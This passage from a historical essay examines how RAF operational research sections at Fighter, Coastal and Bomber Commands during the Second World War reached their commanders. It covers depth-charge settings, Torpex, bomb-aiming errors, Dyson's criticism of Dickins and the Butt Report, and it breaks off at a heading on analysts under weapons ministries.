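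This looks like a natural experiment, in which circumstances change only one thing, though the evidence is thin. If the reporting line alone had been enough, a short move should have done little harm. But the history covers the episode in only a couple of sentences, and gives no dates, figures or examples of poor reports. Its compiler relied mainly on accounts that the sections prepared after the war, and scientists who had disliked the move would have been inclined to blame it for any disappointing work.

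Several other things could also have lowered the standard of work. Larnder left in 1943 to lead Coastal Command's section, and A. F. Wilkins, another of the original Bawdsey scientists, replaced him. Experienced members had been leaving for senior posts in new sections, schoolmasters had often replaced them, and routine statistics still took up time. The history does not record whether the work improved after the section returned to headquarters.

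Even so, the explanation is plausible. At Stanmore, a scientist who found a puzzling figure in a combat report could walk over to the officers who had handled it. At Garston, he had to telephone or arrange a visit, and he was less likely to hear that the staff were about to change a tactic he was studying. The right to see the commander-in-chief would not have made up for the distance, because most of what he needed came from more junior officers.

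In the summer of 1940 the section had been in the opposite position. It did not formally answer to the commander, but it had observers in the filter room day and night. Its report on the radar chain from that summer was still in use after the war, when other NATO countries received it as a guide to how well a reporting system should perform.

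## Coastal Command: what a direct line to the commander achieved and where it stopped

Coastal Command's scientists reported to their commander-in-chief from the start, so the command never had to win control of its section from the developers of radar, as Fighter Command had. Most of their work was on finding and attacking U-boats. The command counted its attacks and the U-boats it sank, so we can trace a recommendation from the analyst to its result and see who could have stopped it.

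In the autumn of 1940 TRE lent the command its first scientist, J. C. Kendrew, to help with ASV, an airborne radar that could find ships and surfaced submarines in the dark. He mostly taught squadrons about the equipment and acted as liaison officer between the command, MAP and TRE. The Air Ministry's history does not count this work as operational research. In March 1941 Blackett became personal scientific adviser to the commander-in-chief, then Sir Frederick Bowhill. The historian Colin Baxter (2021), who has studied the command's letters, credits Air Marshal Sir Philip Joubert with the idea. Joubert, then at the Air Ministry, succeeded Bowhill in June.

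Blackett therefore had access to the commander before he had a staff. The section followed in the summer, after Larnder came from Fighter Command to advise on setting it up. It never had more than about 25 members, while Fighter Command's reached 63, but six of its members were or later became Fellows of the Royal Society. One recruit, quoted by HistoryNet, listed physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among his colleagues, but nearly half were biologists or physiologists, including an authority on how oysters breed. The scientists' standing at headquarters did not impress everyone. One base commander greeted a visiting member with "Another of these scientists! What the hell can they find to do?"

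### Setting the depth charges

A depth charge is an explosive that goes off at a chosen depth. When a U-boat's lookouts saw an aircraft, the boat dived, and the aircraft arrived overhead on average about 50 seconds after the boat disappeared. Brian McCue, a naval analyst who reviewed Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, explains that the usual setting of 100 to 150 feet came from an estimate of how deep a boat could go in that time. Since the boat could also turn or move away unseen, crews spread their charges widely.

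Attacks on U-boats rarely succeeded. E. J. Williams, a physicist who had come to the section from Farnborough, analysed those made up to the middle of 1941. According to Baxter, there were 215, and they had sunk two U-boats. About 1 per cent had definitely sunk a boat, another 2½ per cent had probably done so, and 15 per cent had caused some damage.

Williams also found that in about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than a quarter of a minute. These boats were close to the surface, and the aircrew knew where they were. But the 250-pound depth charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded 100 feet down could not sink a boat on the surface even if the crew aimed it perfectly.

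Charges set deep exploded too far down to hurt the boats crews could see, and they did little good against deep boats because crews had to guess where those were. A boat moving at six knots covers about 150 feet in 15 seconds and 500 feet in 50. If it may have gone in any direction, the area it could be in is about eleven times as large after 50 seconds as after 15, and its depth is uncertain too.

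The old depth setting was designed for the average U-boat. Williams concluded that crews had so little chance of hitting the average boat that they should stop trying and instead set their charges to about 25 feet, for boats on or just below the surface. They should also drop the charges closer together, because they would know where such a boat was. He estimated that it was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer. Baxter reports that Williams expected the proportion of attacks that sank a boat to rise from 1 or 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent.

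Others had already seen part of this. The command's Air Staff knew that surfaced boats were the best targets, and a December 1939 paper had warned against expecting much from attacks on boats that had long been submerged. The Air Ministry's history tentatively attributes that paper to an analysis section attached to an armament group. Nobody changed the settings for another year and a half. An analyst beside the commander was probably better placed to press the point, but Williams also had much better evidence, because the earlier paper appeared only three months into the war.

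Joubert could not make the change by himself, because his command worked under the Navy's operational control and used naval depth charges. The Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Committee accepted Williams's report at its first meeting in the summer of 1941, and by the end of the year crews were using a setting of 50 feet. According to Lancaster University's account of the section's work, errors in the fuses could make this about 65 feet in practice. Persuading the Admiralty had taken a few months, but a 25-foot setting also required a new pistol, the device that fires the charge, which took about a year to get and was not available until July 1942.

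The finding eventually became a routine order in a Coastal Command tactical instruction. Pilots were not usually to attack a boat with 250-pound charges if it would have been under water for more than 30 seconds when the charges exploded. The instruction allowed exceptions, such as a boat threatening a convoy, and left the decision to the pilot.

### The struggle for Torpex

The section also wanted a stronger explosive. The chance of a boat lying partly inside a charge's lethal sphere grew with the cube of the sphere's radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius would raise it by nearly three-quarters. The best filling was Torpex, a mixture of TNT, aluminium powder and RDX, a scarce explosive. Torpex was about 50 per cent more powerful under water than the existing filling.

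The size of the gain depended on how quickly the force of an explosion faded with distance. The Admiralty believed that it fell linearly, according to Lancaster University, while the section found that it fell more nearly with the square of the distance. If doubling the distance halved the force, an explosive 50 per cent more powerful would have a lethal radius 50 per cent larger and a lethal volume 3.4 times as large. If doubling the distance quartered the force, the radius would grow by only 22 per cent and the volume would be 1.8 times as large. The smaller gain was still well worth having, but it made the depth and spacing of the charges relatively more important.

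Joubert took up the section's case. In September 1941 he asked the Air Ministry for RDX, but it offered him an inferior explosive. In December he complained of "the feebleness of the explosive in our depth charges". The Air Ministry replied that RDX for Coastal Command would have to come from other weapons, such as a new 500-pound bomb. At MAP, Patrick Huskinson, the Director of Armament Development, questioned the figures for Torpex and suggested that the Admiralty could divert some of its supply.

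Joubert sent Huskinson's letter to Blackett, who had just moved to the Admiralty. Blackett suspected that Huskinson had played down Torpex, "possibly unconsciously", to stop anyone taking RDX from the RAF's bombs. He was now accusing the technical departments of bias, which he had not done in his memorandum four months earlier. Huskinson had a reasonable point, since the figures came from a few small-scale tests. Blackett answered by calculating, from data in Huskinson's own letter, that a 250-pound charge refilled with Torpex would release 75 per cent more energy.

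The Air Ministry's history blames the delay on the Admiralty, which allocated explosives for the war at sea and put torpedoes and a ship-mounted weapon called Hedgehog ahead of the RAF's depth charges. But the letters Baxter quotes suggest that the Admiralty was not solely responsible. Captain George Creasy, its Director of Anti-Submarine Warfare, told Coastal Command that the RAF had at first taken the whole supply of RDX, and that the Navy had struggled for a long time to get half. The first Torpex depth charges reached the squadrons at the end of April 1942. By June, Creasy could promise an increase from 600 a month to 3,000.

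The analysts had the support of Joubert, their commander, and of his Senior Air Staff Officer and Creasy, but they still waited seven months for the first charges. Their direct access to Joubert could not help them further, because he had no authority over the people who held the RDX.

Even a decision in Coastal Command's favour could be overturned quickly. Bernard Lovell, who worked on airborne radar at TRE, later recalled a meeting about 200 new radar sets intended for Bomber Command. After a long argument, Coastal Command won some of them. Before Lovell was back at his laboratory, Sir Arthur Harris, Bomber Command's commander-in-chief, had telephoned the Prime Minister and got the decision reversed.

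### The 600-pound bomb

Joubert and his scientists agreed about Torpex but not about what to do when its results seemed disappointing. In March 1942, a month before the first Torpex charges arrived, Joubert had asked the Air Ministry for a much larger weapon that aircraft could drop from as high as 5,000 feet. It became the 600-pound anti-submarine bomb. By the summer he wanted it even more, because the improved depth charges were sinking a submarine in only about 6 per cent of attacks, and he had hoped for at least 20 per cent.

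Either the charges were too weak or they were falling too far from the target. Aircrews believed they usually missed by only about 20 yards along the line of flight and 10 yards to the side. If they were right, the charges were too weak and bigger ones made sense. The section thought crews aimed much less accurately in the excitement of an attack than when practising. In that case the command needed better aim, and many small charges would be more likely to score a hit than a few big ones.

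The section's estimate had already reached the top of the headquarters. In January 1942 Joubert's Senior Air Staff Officer, G. B. A. Baker, told MAP that the average error was 60 to 80 yards, citing the section. But Joubert and the Air Staff kept accepting the crews' figure. Baxter suggests that blaming the aim would have reflected badly on Joubert's crews, though Joubert may sincerely have believed them.

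The historian Christina Goulter, cited by Baxter, found that no operational research scientist was at the meeting that decided to go ahead with the bomb. C. H. Waddington, who later led the section, judged the decision "almost certainly a mistake". The section's right to approach the commander evidently did not guarantee it a place at the meetings where he and his officers made decisions. But attending might not have changed the outcome, because the Air Staff knew what the scientists thought and accused them of ignoring the value of a big bang even when it failed to damage a U-boat. The section did not yet have evidence that would compel the officers to agree.

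The command fitted some aircraft with a camera and a mirror to photograph the target, and the section used the pictures to work out where the charges had fallen. The errors were about 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight and roughly half that to the side. On average, the middle of the stick, the line of charges from one attack, fell some 60 yards ahead of the U-boat's conning tower.

The command's own instructions had caused much of this error. They told crews to aim ahead of the boat to allow for its movement while the charges fell. A charge dropped from 100 feet takes about two and a half seconds to reach the water, and a boat making ten knots moves about 14 yards in that time. Crews had learned to allow far too much, and a bigger bomb would not have corrected their aim.

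The 600-pound bomb never became important. Over the whole war, Coastal Command dropped 97 of them in 28 attacks, compared with 5,790 Torpex depth charges in 1,170 attacks. Its one success in 1943 is little evidence of how well it would have worked with wider use, because it was meant for attacks from a height. When U-boats began fighting back on the surface that summer and shooting down more aircraft, some critics wanted crews to bomb from higher up. Slessor, who had replaced Joubert in February, refused to give up low-level attacks.

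### From 3 per cent to 40

After measuring the errors, the section reversed some of its earlier advice. Williams had wanted the charges closer together, but the section now recommended increasing the spacing from 36 feet to 100. A stick of six charges 36 feet apart extends only 90 feet on either side of its centre, so every charge misses if the centre falls 60 yards (180 feet) from the target. At 100 feet apart, the stick extends 250 feet each way. A boat might then lie in a gap between two charges, but the section calculated that the wider spacing would raise the proportion of attacks that sank a boat from 19 to 26 per cent.

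The command accepted this in March 1943 and issued the section's report as a tactical memorandum. No other department had to supply anything. The command had acted just as quickly early in 1942, when the section compared radar ranges and found that one squadron's sets performed much worse than the rest. Within six weeks, it had taken the squadron out of the line to re-equip it.

But some disputes dragged on even when the command could have settled them itself. TRE's theory predicted that ASV's range would increase with the square root of an aircraft's height, and early trials seemed to confirm this. The section found that in operations the range grew much more slowly above 500 to 1,000 feet, while sea echoes kept spreading across more of the screen. With the radar then in use, crews searching for U-boats gained little by flying above 2,000 feet. TRE and the command's Signals Branch argued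 with the section about this until the autumn of 1942, when the Germans introduced a countermeasure to the radar. For later sets, the command based its instructions on operational results.

The section could contradict TRE because it did not work for TRE. Even with access to the commander, it had to argue at length to persuade the officers who relied on TRE's advice.

According to the Air Ministry's history, the share of attacks on visible U-boats that sank the target rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944. Several changes contributed, and they depended on different people.

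| Change | In use | The section's part | Who else was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-foot depth setting | End of 1941 | Made the case for a shallower setting | The Admiralty committee |
| Torpex filling | From April 1942 | Pressed the command to obtain it | The departments that shared out RDX |
| 25-foot depth setting | Summer 1942 | Proposed it | The makers of a new pistol |
| 100-foot spacing | March 1943 | Calculated it | Coastal Command's Air Staff |
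| Better aim | During 1943 | Measured the errors | Instructors and aircrews |

Williams's change of setting cannot by itself explain most of the rise. In the second half of 1942, with the 25-foot setting and Torpex both in use, about 7 per cent of attacks sank a boat, several times the earlier rate but short of the 10 to 20 per cent he had expected. Blackett remembered a better result. MacTutor's *Evan James Williams* quotes his 1945 obituary of Williams, which says that the command made the changes and attained the predicted results. Blackett also liked to recall that captured U-boat crews suspected a powerful new explosive when the British had only altered a depth setting, but Baxter points out that the British had also introduced a new explosive, Torpex.

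Torpex and the 25-foot setting arrived within a few months of each other, so we cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed. Joubert thought the setting had probably done at least as much as Torpex. Most of the later improvement came after the photographic study, when crews trained much harder at bombing. They needed the practice because a typical crew made only one attack in 500 hours of flying. The section can take credit for finding the crews' errors, but the instructors and crews had to correct them.

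The section also sometimes misjudged equipment. It worked hard to promote a low-level bombsight that failed, and was pessimistic about the only one that eventually succeeded. Even then, crews sank more boats by judging the moment of release by eye than with any bombsight.

Some accounts also give the section too much credit for repainting the aircraft. In HistoryNet's version, Blackett calculated in April 1941 that aircraft should have been seeing four times as many U-boats as they were, and weeks later traced the shortfall to the aircraft's black undersides. But according to the Air Ministry's history, No. 15 Group had already asked that spring to paint its aircraft light blue underneath. The section encouraged the paint experiments, and by the end of the year the undersides and sides were white.

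### The Bay of Biscay

In the arguments over Torpex and bomb aiming, the analysts asked how the command could sink more U-boats with the aircraft it had. They also studied how many aircraft it should have, and their commander was competing with others for aircraft.

U-boats based in western France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. Coastal Command wanted to attack them there, while its opponents thought this wasted aircraft that could be bombing Germany. In 1942 Williams developed a way to estimate what the patrols could achieve. He started from the obvious fact that sightings depend on how much sea the aircraft search and how many surfaced boats it contains:

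sightings = hours flown × speed × effective width searched × surfaced U-boats per square mile

Suppose aircraft fly for 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour and effectively search a strip five miles wide. They cover 600,000 square miles, counting repeated searches. If ten surfaced U-boats are spread over a bay of 300,000 square miles, the aircraft should make 20 sightings. If they make only ten, the effective width is two and a half miles, perhaps because lookouts on the U-boats are seeing the aircraft first. The Admiralty could estimate the number of boats crossing the bay, so the section could compare patrols and predict the results of new ones.

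Williams's section predicted that attacks in the bay would be decisive. The question went to the national Anti-U-boat Committee in March 1943, and Slessor strengthened the patrols without weakening convoy protection or the bombing of Germany. Between May and early August, aircraft sank 28 U-boats there. The boats then returned to crossing submerged by day, and in October, 70 crossed with the loss of one. The section maintained that they never recovered from the summer's losses and the failure of their attacks on convoys. Its forecast was right about how effective the patrols could be, but they were that effective only while the boats surfaced in daylight.

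The section also calculated that air cover had saved about 43 ships over 38 days of convoy battles. It compared the 24 ships lost on those days with the 75 lost on 43 days without cover, when the U-boat packs were about the same size. This was a strong argument for giving the command more long-range aircraft.

Nothing suggests that the scientists distorted these figures to please their commander. They openly opposed his staff on other matters, and Slessor resisted their advice about the bay. But in a 1946 foreword to Waddington's history of the section, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, he gave Blackett, Williams, Larnder and others much of the credit for the victory there. Still, when an analyst's findings support a commander's claim to more aircraft, people who must choose between commands have reason to check them, and to do so they need to know about the findings that do not support him.

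### Larnder's rules

Larnder wrote his rules for the section's reports on 9 June 1943, after succeeding Williams as its head. The scientists could criticise the command freely in a draft, but they needed permission before any report went outside. The section first sent the draft to the branch most concerned, suggested who should receive the report, and asked the branch to draft a covering letter. The commander-in-chief, or the Senior Air Staff Officer in his absence, then had to approve the report and the letter before anyone could make copies.

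This let the branch correct mistakes, which it was well qualified to do. It also meant that the officers whose work a report criticised helped decide how outsiders would see it.

Larnder illustrated the difference between internal and external reports with an investigation that identifies the best way to use a piece of equipment and shows that the command has consistently used it badly. He wrote that other commands should learn the best method, but that telling them about the poor performance would do no good. The section should therefore rewrite the report so that an outside reader could not work out that the command had failed.

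He assumed too quickly that knowing about the failure was of no use to others. Under his rules, a version of the bomb-aiming study for readers outside the command could have explained where to aim without revealing that the command's instructions had led crews to aim too far ahead. Another air force whose instructions contained the same mistake might have taken the advice as a minor refinement. Anyone deciding how to divide aircraft between commands would also have wanted to know how many attacks Coastal Command had been wasting.

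But the restriction helped to make the internal reports candid. The scientists depended on the branches for records and explanations. An armament officer who expected the Air Ministry to read every criticism of his work would have had good reason to supply less information and to contest the findings. Because the commander controlled who saw a report, his staff could help with an inquiry that might embarrass them. The commander could also tolerate blunt criticism, since he needed to know what was going wrong and could try to correct it before anyone else found out.

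The same control allowed the commander to hide failures from people who had good reason to know about them. He was competing for aircraft, radar and explosives, and evidence that his command used them badly would have helped his rivals. A section that sent its findings straight to the Air Ministry would have made failures harder to hide, but it would probably have learned less from the command's officers.

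Reputations were also protected outside operational research, and this continued after the war. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, a memoir of work on the Admiralty's staff history, records an order to avoid even implied criticism of any policy, person or institution involved in the battle.

Williams's depth-charge report had to include the command's poor results to persuade the Admiralty, because the case for a new setting depended on them. Joubert had little reason to hide them, since they reflected badly on the charges and their settings, and he needed other departments to improve both. He complained freely to the Air Ministry and the Admiralty about his weapons but was slow to accept that his crews' aim was also at fault. A commander who controls what leaves his headquarters will probably disclose failures he blames on his suppliers more readily than those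 of his own people.

However, Coastal Command could not keep its failings entirely to itself. Naval officers worked at its headquarters, and Blackett and Williams both knew a great deal about what the command had been doing wrong when they left the section for posts at the Admiralty.

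## Bomber Command: direct access and the dispute over whether it was used

Bomber Command formally gave its scientists nearly everything Blackett had asked for. They worked at the command's headquarters near High Wycombe, they could see the records of past operations, and their head could go to the commander-in-chief whenever he wished. But people who knew the section, and historians who have studied it, disagree about whether its head ever used that right to say anything unwelcome.

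Basil Dickins, a civil servant from MAP's Directorate of Scientific Research, headed Bomber Command's Operational Research Section. For most of the war his commander was Sir Arthur Harris, who took over in February 1942 and believed that heavy bombing of German cities could defeat Germany.

### Dickins's place at headquarters

Dickins had been studying bomber losses since August 1940, when he began writing monthly reports on how German fighters intercepted British aircraft at night. A year later Harris's predecessor, Sir Richard Peirse, asked for a section like those at Fighter and Coastal Commands. The new section formally began work on 18 September 1941, with Dickins in charge.

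According to the Air Ministry's history, the section first reported to the Senior Air Staff Officer and later to a Deputy Commander-in-Chief, once the RAF had created that post. Sir Robert Saundby held both posts in turn, so the scientists dealt with the same senior officer for years. Dickins also had direct access to the commander-in-chief "at all times".

The section had 36 members by the end of 1942, and by 1944 it normally had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants. One team studied the success of raids and another studied losses. Others handled statistics, radar aids, manpower, and general work such as the reports on each raid. Some members went to the bomber groups as "one man sections" to help with daily problems and send data back.

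Dickins's rank stayed the same as his staff grew. Like the other section heads, he ranked with a wing commander, one rank below the group captain in charge of operations and three below Saundby, an air vice-marshal. By 1944 Harris was five ranks above him. Direct access let Dickins into the commander's office, but an air chief marshal was not used to hearing disagreement from someone so junior.

On smaller matters his rank seems to have done little harm. In February 1942 the section reported that crews needed more practice in reading maps at operational heights. *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* (Wakelam, 2011) describes the replies in the command's files. The wing commander responsible for navigation answered within a day, asking to publish a shortened version for the training schools, and Saundby approved it within about a week.

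The section's terms of reference probably restricted it more than Dickins's rank did. Peirse wanted the section to increase the number of bombs on the target for each aircraft lost. By that measure, a raid that puts 300 tons of bombs on its target and loses five aircraft (60 tons per aircraft lost) is twice as good as one that puts 600 tons on its target and loses 20 (30 tons per aircraft lost). The result is the same whether the target is an oil refinery or a residential district, so the command couldn't use this measure to decide which to bomb.

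A separate body, the Ministry of Home Security's R.E.8 branch, assessed what the bombing did to Germany. It had learned about bomb damage from German raids on Britain, and an Air Ministry directorate supervised its work. *Operational Research in Bomber Command*, the section's manuscript history, has 21 chapters on subjects such as navigation, night tactics and radio countermeasures. Only one covers the effectiveness of the weapons and of the bombing in general.

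### Dyson's charge

The best-known critic of Dickins is Freeman Dyson, later a famous physicist, who joined the section in July 1943 at 19. Dyson (2006) wrote in *A Failure of Intelligence* that Dickins gave Harris "information rather than advice" and never seriously questioned Harris's tactics or strategy. He had been harsher in a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, calling Dickins spineless and saying he never told Harris anything Harris did not want to hear.

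Dyson explained this by comparing Dickins with Blackett, who was an eminent scientist with a university post to return to. Blackett could threaten to resign if a commander ignored him, and admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins had neither advantage, and Dyson thought Dickins's career depended on pleasing Harris.

MAP, however, employed the section's members. Dyson understood this arrangement as a way to keep them independent, since the air force did not pay its advisers. Dickins's salary was fairly secure, because Harris could not have dismissed him from the civil service. But Harris could presumably have asked MAP to replace him at headquarters, and a scientist sent back by a commander-in-chief would have had trouble getting another such post.

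In the main example in Dyson's essay, he and Reuben Smeed, who led the work on losses, wanted to remove two gun turrets from each heavy bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. They expected the lighter, more streamlined aircraft to fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. Even if just as many bombers had been lost, each would have carried five men instead of seven. Dyson wrote that Dickins never had the courage to press the proposal on Harris, although Harris might have listened.

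The case for removing the turrets rested partly on a study of whether experienced crews survived better. The command told new crews that their chances would improve after the first few operations. Dyson compared the loss rates of experienced and new crews within each raid, because some raids were much more dangerous than others and the two groups might not have flown on them equally often.

Suppose 100 bombers of one type go on a raid, experienced crews fly 40 of them, and five of the 100 fail to return. If experience makes no difference, on average two of the five lost bombers should have had experienced crews. If only one did, the analyst records a difference of minus one. One raid is too few to prove anything, so the analyst adds up the differences over many raids. If experience helps, the total becomes clearly negative. Otherwise, it stays within the range that chance would produce.

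Dyson had devised this method to test Monica, a radar that warned crews of an aircraft behind them, and had found that Monica saved no bombers. The same method showed no benefit from experience either. About a quarter of crews at that time survived a tour of 30 operations, as they would with a constant loss rate of about 4.5 per cent per operation.

The command never accepted the result, but Dyson blamed the section for this, and himself in particular, because they had not taken their own finding seriously enough. If skill did not help, something was probably killing crews before they could react. German fighters were flying underneath the bombers and firing upwards with guns the crews could not see. Smeed interviewed men who had been shot down and had escaped back to Britain, and most of them said they had never seen a fighter. The section still did not work out what was happening in time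 to do anything about it, so even a braver head of the section could not have told Harris about the guns. Dyson said the failure was the section's own fault.

Dyson knew what the losses group had found and what Smeed thought, and he could see that the turrets stayed on the aircraft. But he worked in a subsection under Smeed, who worked under Dickins, so he was poorly placed to know everything Dickins said to Harris. He also arrived when the section was nearly two years old, and he was recalling it more than 50 years later.

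In the interview he inferred that the command was deliberately keeping out Blackett and people like him, because none of them visited. This is possible, but Blackett also had a full-time job at the Admiralty. Even with Blackett's advantages, scientists sometimes lost the argument, as Coastal Command's did when they failed to stop the 600-pound bomb.

### The case for the section

In a passage that the Air Ministry's history quotes, Harris said after the war that many problems would have remained insoluble without the section, and that solving others would have taken trial and error and lost aircrews' lives. His praise does little to settle whether the section used its direct access, since a commander would speak well of scientists whether they had corrected his mistakes or never troubled him.

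Dickins remembered the relationship as good. In a passage from the section's history that Wakelam quotes, he wrote that frank opinions and advice "were always welcomed", even when nobody had asked for them. He was in a better position than Dyson to know, but he was also defending his own record.

Wakelam's evidence is stronger because he worked from the files, which include comments officers wrote at the time. In his doctoral thesis, *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945* (2006), he argued that Harris and his senior officers relied on the scientists for many important decisions. He later developed the research into a book, *The Science of Bombing* (2009). Terry Copp, who supervised the thesis, agrees, writing in *Bomber Command Strategy* (2017) that Harris relied on the section throughout the war.

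Wakelam is a former military pilot, and his 2011 article aims to defend Harris against critics who considered him stupid or hostile to technology. That aim affects his choice of evidence, because any advice Harris took counts against the charge of stupidity, even if it did not concern his main beliefs. Dyson complained about what Harris did not hear, which files of accepted reports are unlikely to show.

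The files refute Dyson's claim in its strongest form. In January 1943 the section reported that part of the force was still failing to find its targets, and that even expert crews sometimes failed. It asked for changes to the bomb aimer's compartment and to the selection and training of bomb aimers. These findings would have been unwelcome to Harris, who had led the command for about a year, but he told Saundby to fix the technical problems.

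### The losses review of February 1944

An exchange from the winter of 1943–44 is a better test because it took place while Dyson was at headquarters and concerned losses, his subject. Harris had begun a series of heavy attacks on Berlin in November and expected them to knock Germany out of the war. By late March, Bomber Command had lost 492 bombers in the campaign.

On 10 February Dickins sent Saundby a review of losses and German defensive tactics, suggesting that the command overhaul its own tactics. A conference at headquarters endorsed the proposals on 20 February. Saundby passed the study to Harris, who replied on the 25th, "I agree." Harris added that most of it had already been in their minds and that the command had tried some of it. The bomber groups sent favourable comments, and on 22 March headquarters issued a letter describing the new tactics.

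Eight days later 795 bombers set out for Nuremberg. Their route included a straight leg of about 250 miles that passed close to two beacons where German fighters gathered, and the planners had arranged no diversionary raids. Ninety-five aircraft, 12 per cent of the force, did not return. Wakelam thinks applying the scientists' recommendations might have saved many of the crews.

The exchange shows that Dickins did question the command's tactics when losses were high and the subject was sensitive, and that Harris could accept such advice in a single sentence. But it doesn't show Dickins telling Harris something he didn't want to hear, since by his own account Harris had been thinking along the same lines.

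It also does not show Dickins using his direct access. The review went to Saundby, then to a conference, and then from Saundby to Harris, who addressed his answer to Saundby. Harris had also replied through Saundby to the report of January 1943 and to a study of attacks on Essen the previous summer. In these cases the section's findings reached Harris through the ordinary chain, which worked because Saundby supported them.

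The lack of minutes could mean that Dickins argued with Harris in private conversation, or that he decided not to raise some proposals, possibly including Dyson's turret proposal. Harris could have ordered a trial of that proposal with a few squadrons, although he would have needed MAP's help to change bombers still in production.

The exchange includes no discussion of whether the command should have been attacking Berlin at all. The review covered how bombers could reach such targets with fewer losses. Dyson was right that this seriously limited the section's advice, but its terms of reference did not include judging the strategy. A bolder man in Dickins's place might have raised the question anyway, though Harris could have correctly replied that choosing the strategy was not the section's job.

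### Railways before the invasion

Harris sometimes decided on the conclusion before anyone had done the analysis. On 31 December 1943 he asked Saundby for a paper on what Bomber Command could contribute to the invasion of France. Harris wanted to limit that contribution, so he told Saundby to emphasise that heavy bombers were as a rule ineffective against precise targets and that railways were "an entirely unprofitable target".

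The section's figures supported Harris. The air headquarters for the invasion had calculated that one ton of bombs per acre would destroy a railway yard. Allowing for aircraft that turned back and crews that missed badly, the section estimated that a 50-acre yard would need 110 sorties using Oboe, an accurate radio guidance system with a limited range. With H2S, a radar that showed a rough picture of the ground, it would need well over 1,000. Harris pointed out that the required density was two or three times the highest his command had ever achieved.

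The invasion headquarters had its own scientist, Solly Zuckerman, who challenged Harris's case. The command then attacked French railway yards in March and April 1944, and the section analysed the results. On 11 targets the bombers needed 1.72 times the weight of bombs originally estimated, and four of those targets still required further attacks on important buildings.

The difficulties were therefore real, and nothing suggests that the scientists invented them to please Harris. But seven of the 11 targets did not need those further attacks, which is hard to reconcile with his description of railways as entirely unprofitable. Wakelam takes Harris's side, and says in a footnote that later accuracy figures would have been a good reason to tell Zuckerman to back off. Yet without Zuckerman, the invasion planners would have had to rely on calculations from a headquarters that did not want the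 job, and even honest figures can mislead when the person who commissions them has already chosen the argument they are to support.

### The Butt Report

The most damaging study of Bomber Command's accuracy came from outside the command. In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, examined photographs that bombers had taken on night raids in June and July. He was working for Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser and head of the Prime Minister's Statistical Section.

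Butt compared 633 photographs with the crews' reports. His main results covered only aircraft whose crews were recorded as having attacked the target.

| Raids | Share of these aircraft that came within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All raids | One in three |
| French ports | Two in three |
| Germany as a whole | One in four |
| The Ruhr | One in ten |
| At full moon | Two in five |
| At new moon | One in fifteen |

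Butt's five-mile standard was generous. A circle of that radius covers about 78 square miles, so a crew could meet the standard and still drop its bombs in open country.

Later accounts give different figures, mostly because they count different aircraft. According to the Air Ministry's history, about a quarter of the bombers claiming to have attacked their targets had done so, which matches Butt's figure for Germany alone. The historian Richard Overy, in a lecture published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2013), says that one in five of the bombers sent out got within five miles. His figure includes the roughly one-third of aircraft that never claimed to have attacked, and Butt's one in three of the rest is about 22 per cent of all the aircraft sent.

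Bomber Command's section could not have written the report, because it formally began a month after Butt finished on 18 August. Dickins had been studying losses, and the few scientists already at the headquarters worked on radio and armament problems. There had also been little evidence to study until recently. According to Overy, the RAF had only 13 suitable cameras for its bombers in December 1940 and 75 by the following March.

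But the RAF already knew of the problem. In October 1940 Peirse had told Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, that only one in three to one in five of his aircraft found their main target, depending on the distance. That December, photographs of two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen showed no major damage, although nearly 300 aircraft had supposedly bombed them. The Air Staff's plan for attacking German oil nevertheless assumed that half the bombers would find their targets. The Air Ministry's own accuracy checks in April and June 1941 also found large errors.

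When Butt's report arrived, Peirse doubted its figures because he thought his bombers had done more damage than the figures implied. Saundby suggested that squadron commanders had given the cameras to the crews they trusted least, though Harris later thought they had given them to the best crews. There were also sound technical objections, since the photographs covered only about a tenth of the sorties, crews were still learning to use the cameras, and nearly half the pictures had not been taken at the moment of bombing.

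If the report had come from a section under rules like Larnder's, these objections could have kept it inside the headquarters. A commander who did not believe the figures would have been unlikely to approve a letter supporting them, and might reasonably have asked for a larger sample first. Instead, Cherwell took the report to Churchill and told him that the figures, even if inaccurate, were striking enough to show how badly the bombers needed better navigation. Churchill asked Portal for proposals. Portal also doubted the figures, but he agreed that this was perhaps the greatest operational problem the RAF faced.

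Butt and Cherwell had little technical knowledge that the RAF lacked, but they had two advantages. They did not need Peirse's consent to ask how many crews found the target, and they could give the answer to someone who was deciding how much of the country's industry should go into building bombers. Peirse had a strong interest in that decision. He had been frank with Portal about his crews' failures, but Portal had held the same command before him and also wanted a larger bomber force.

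In October 1941 the new section surveyed the previous three months and found that only 15 per cent of bombs had fallen within five miles of the target, a worse result than Butt's. So scientists who answered to the commander could report a serious failure, but Churchill and Portal had already taken up the question by then, and a reassuring answer would have been hard to defend.

The section could also help explain why crews got lost, which Butt's photographs could not show. It went through navigators' logs from 1941 and found a problem that the training staff could correct. About 60 per cent of navigators took radio bearings, but few of them could have used these to work out their position.

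Overy traces Britain's turn to bombing whole urban areas mainly to the RAF's study of German raids on Britain, though historians have often attributed it to the Butt Report. He dates the commitment to a directive of 9 July 1941, before Butt had begun. The report put pressure on the RAF to improve navigation. It did not lead the government to give up bombing cities, although in September Churchill told Portal that he doubted whether bombing alone could be decisive.

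Cherwell did not depend on the commander, but he had his own opinions about bombing. In the spring of 1942 he used the evidence that bombing was inaccurate to argue that the command should aim to destroy German workers' houses, since it could at least hit a city. Blackett, by then at the Admiralty, thought Cherwell's estimate of what this could achieve was 600 per cent too high. Sir Henry Tizard, another senior scientific adviser, warned that the figures might lead the War Cabinet to the wrong decision.

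The Cabinet asked a High Court judge, Sir John Singleton, to consider the competing views. Dickins's section had better access to the raid records than any of these men, but it belonged to the command whose share of the war effort they were arguing about.

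## Analysts under weapons ministries: the Army, the Navy and the Air Ministry's dispute with MAP

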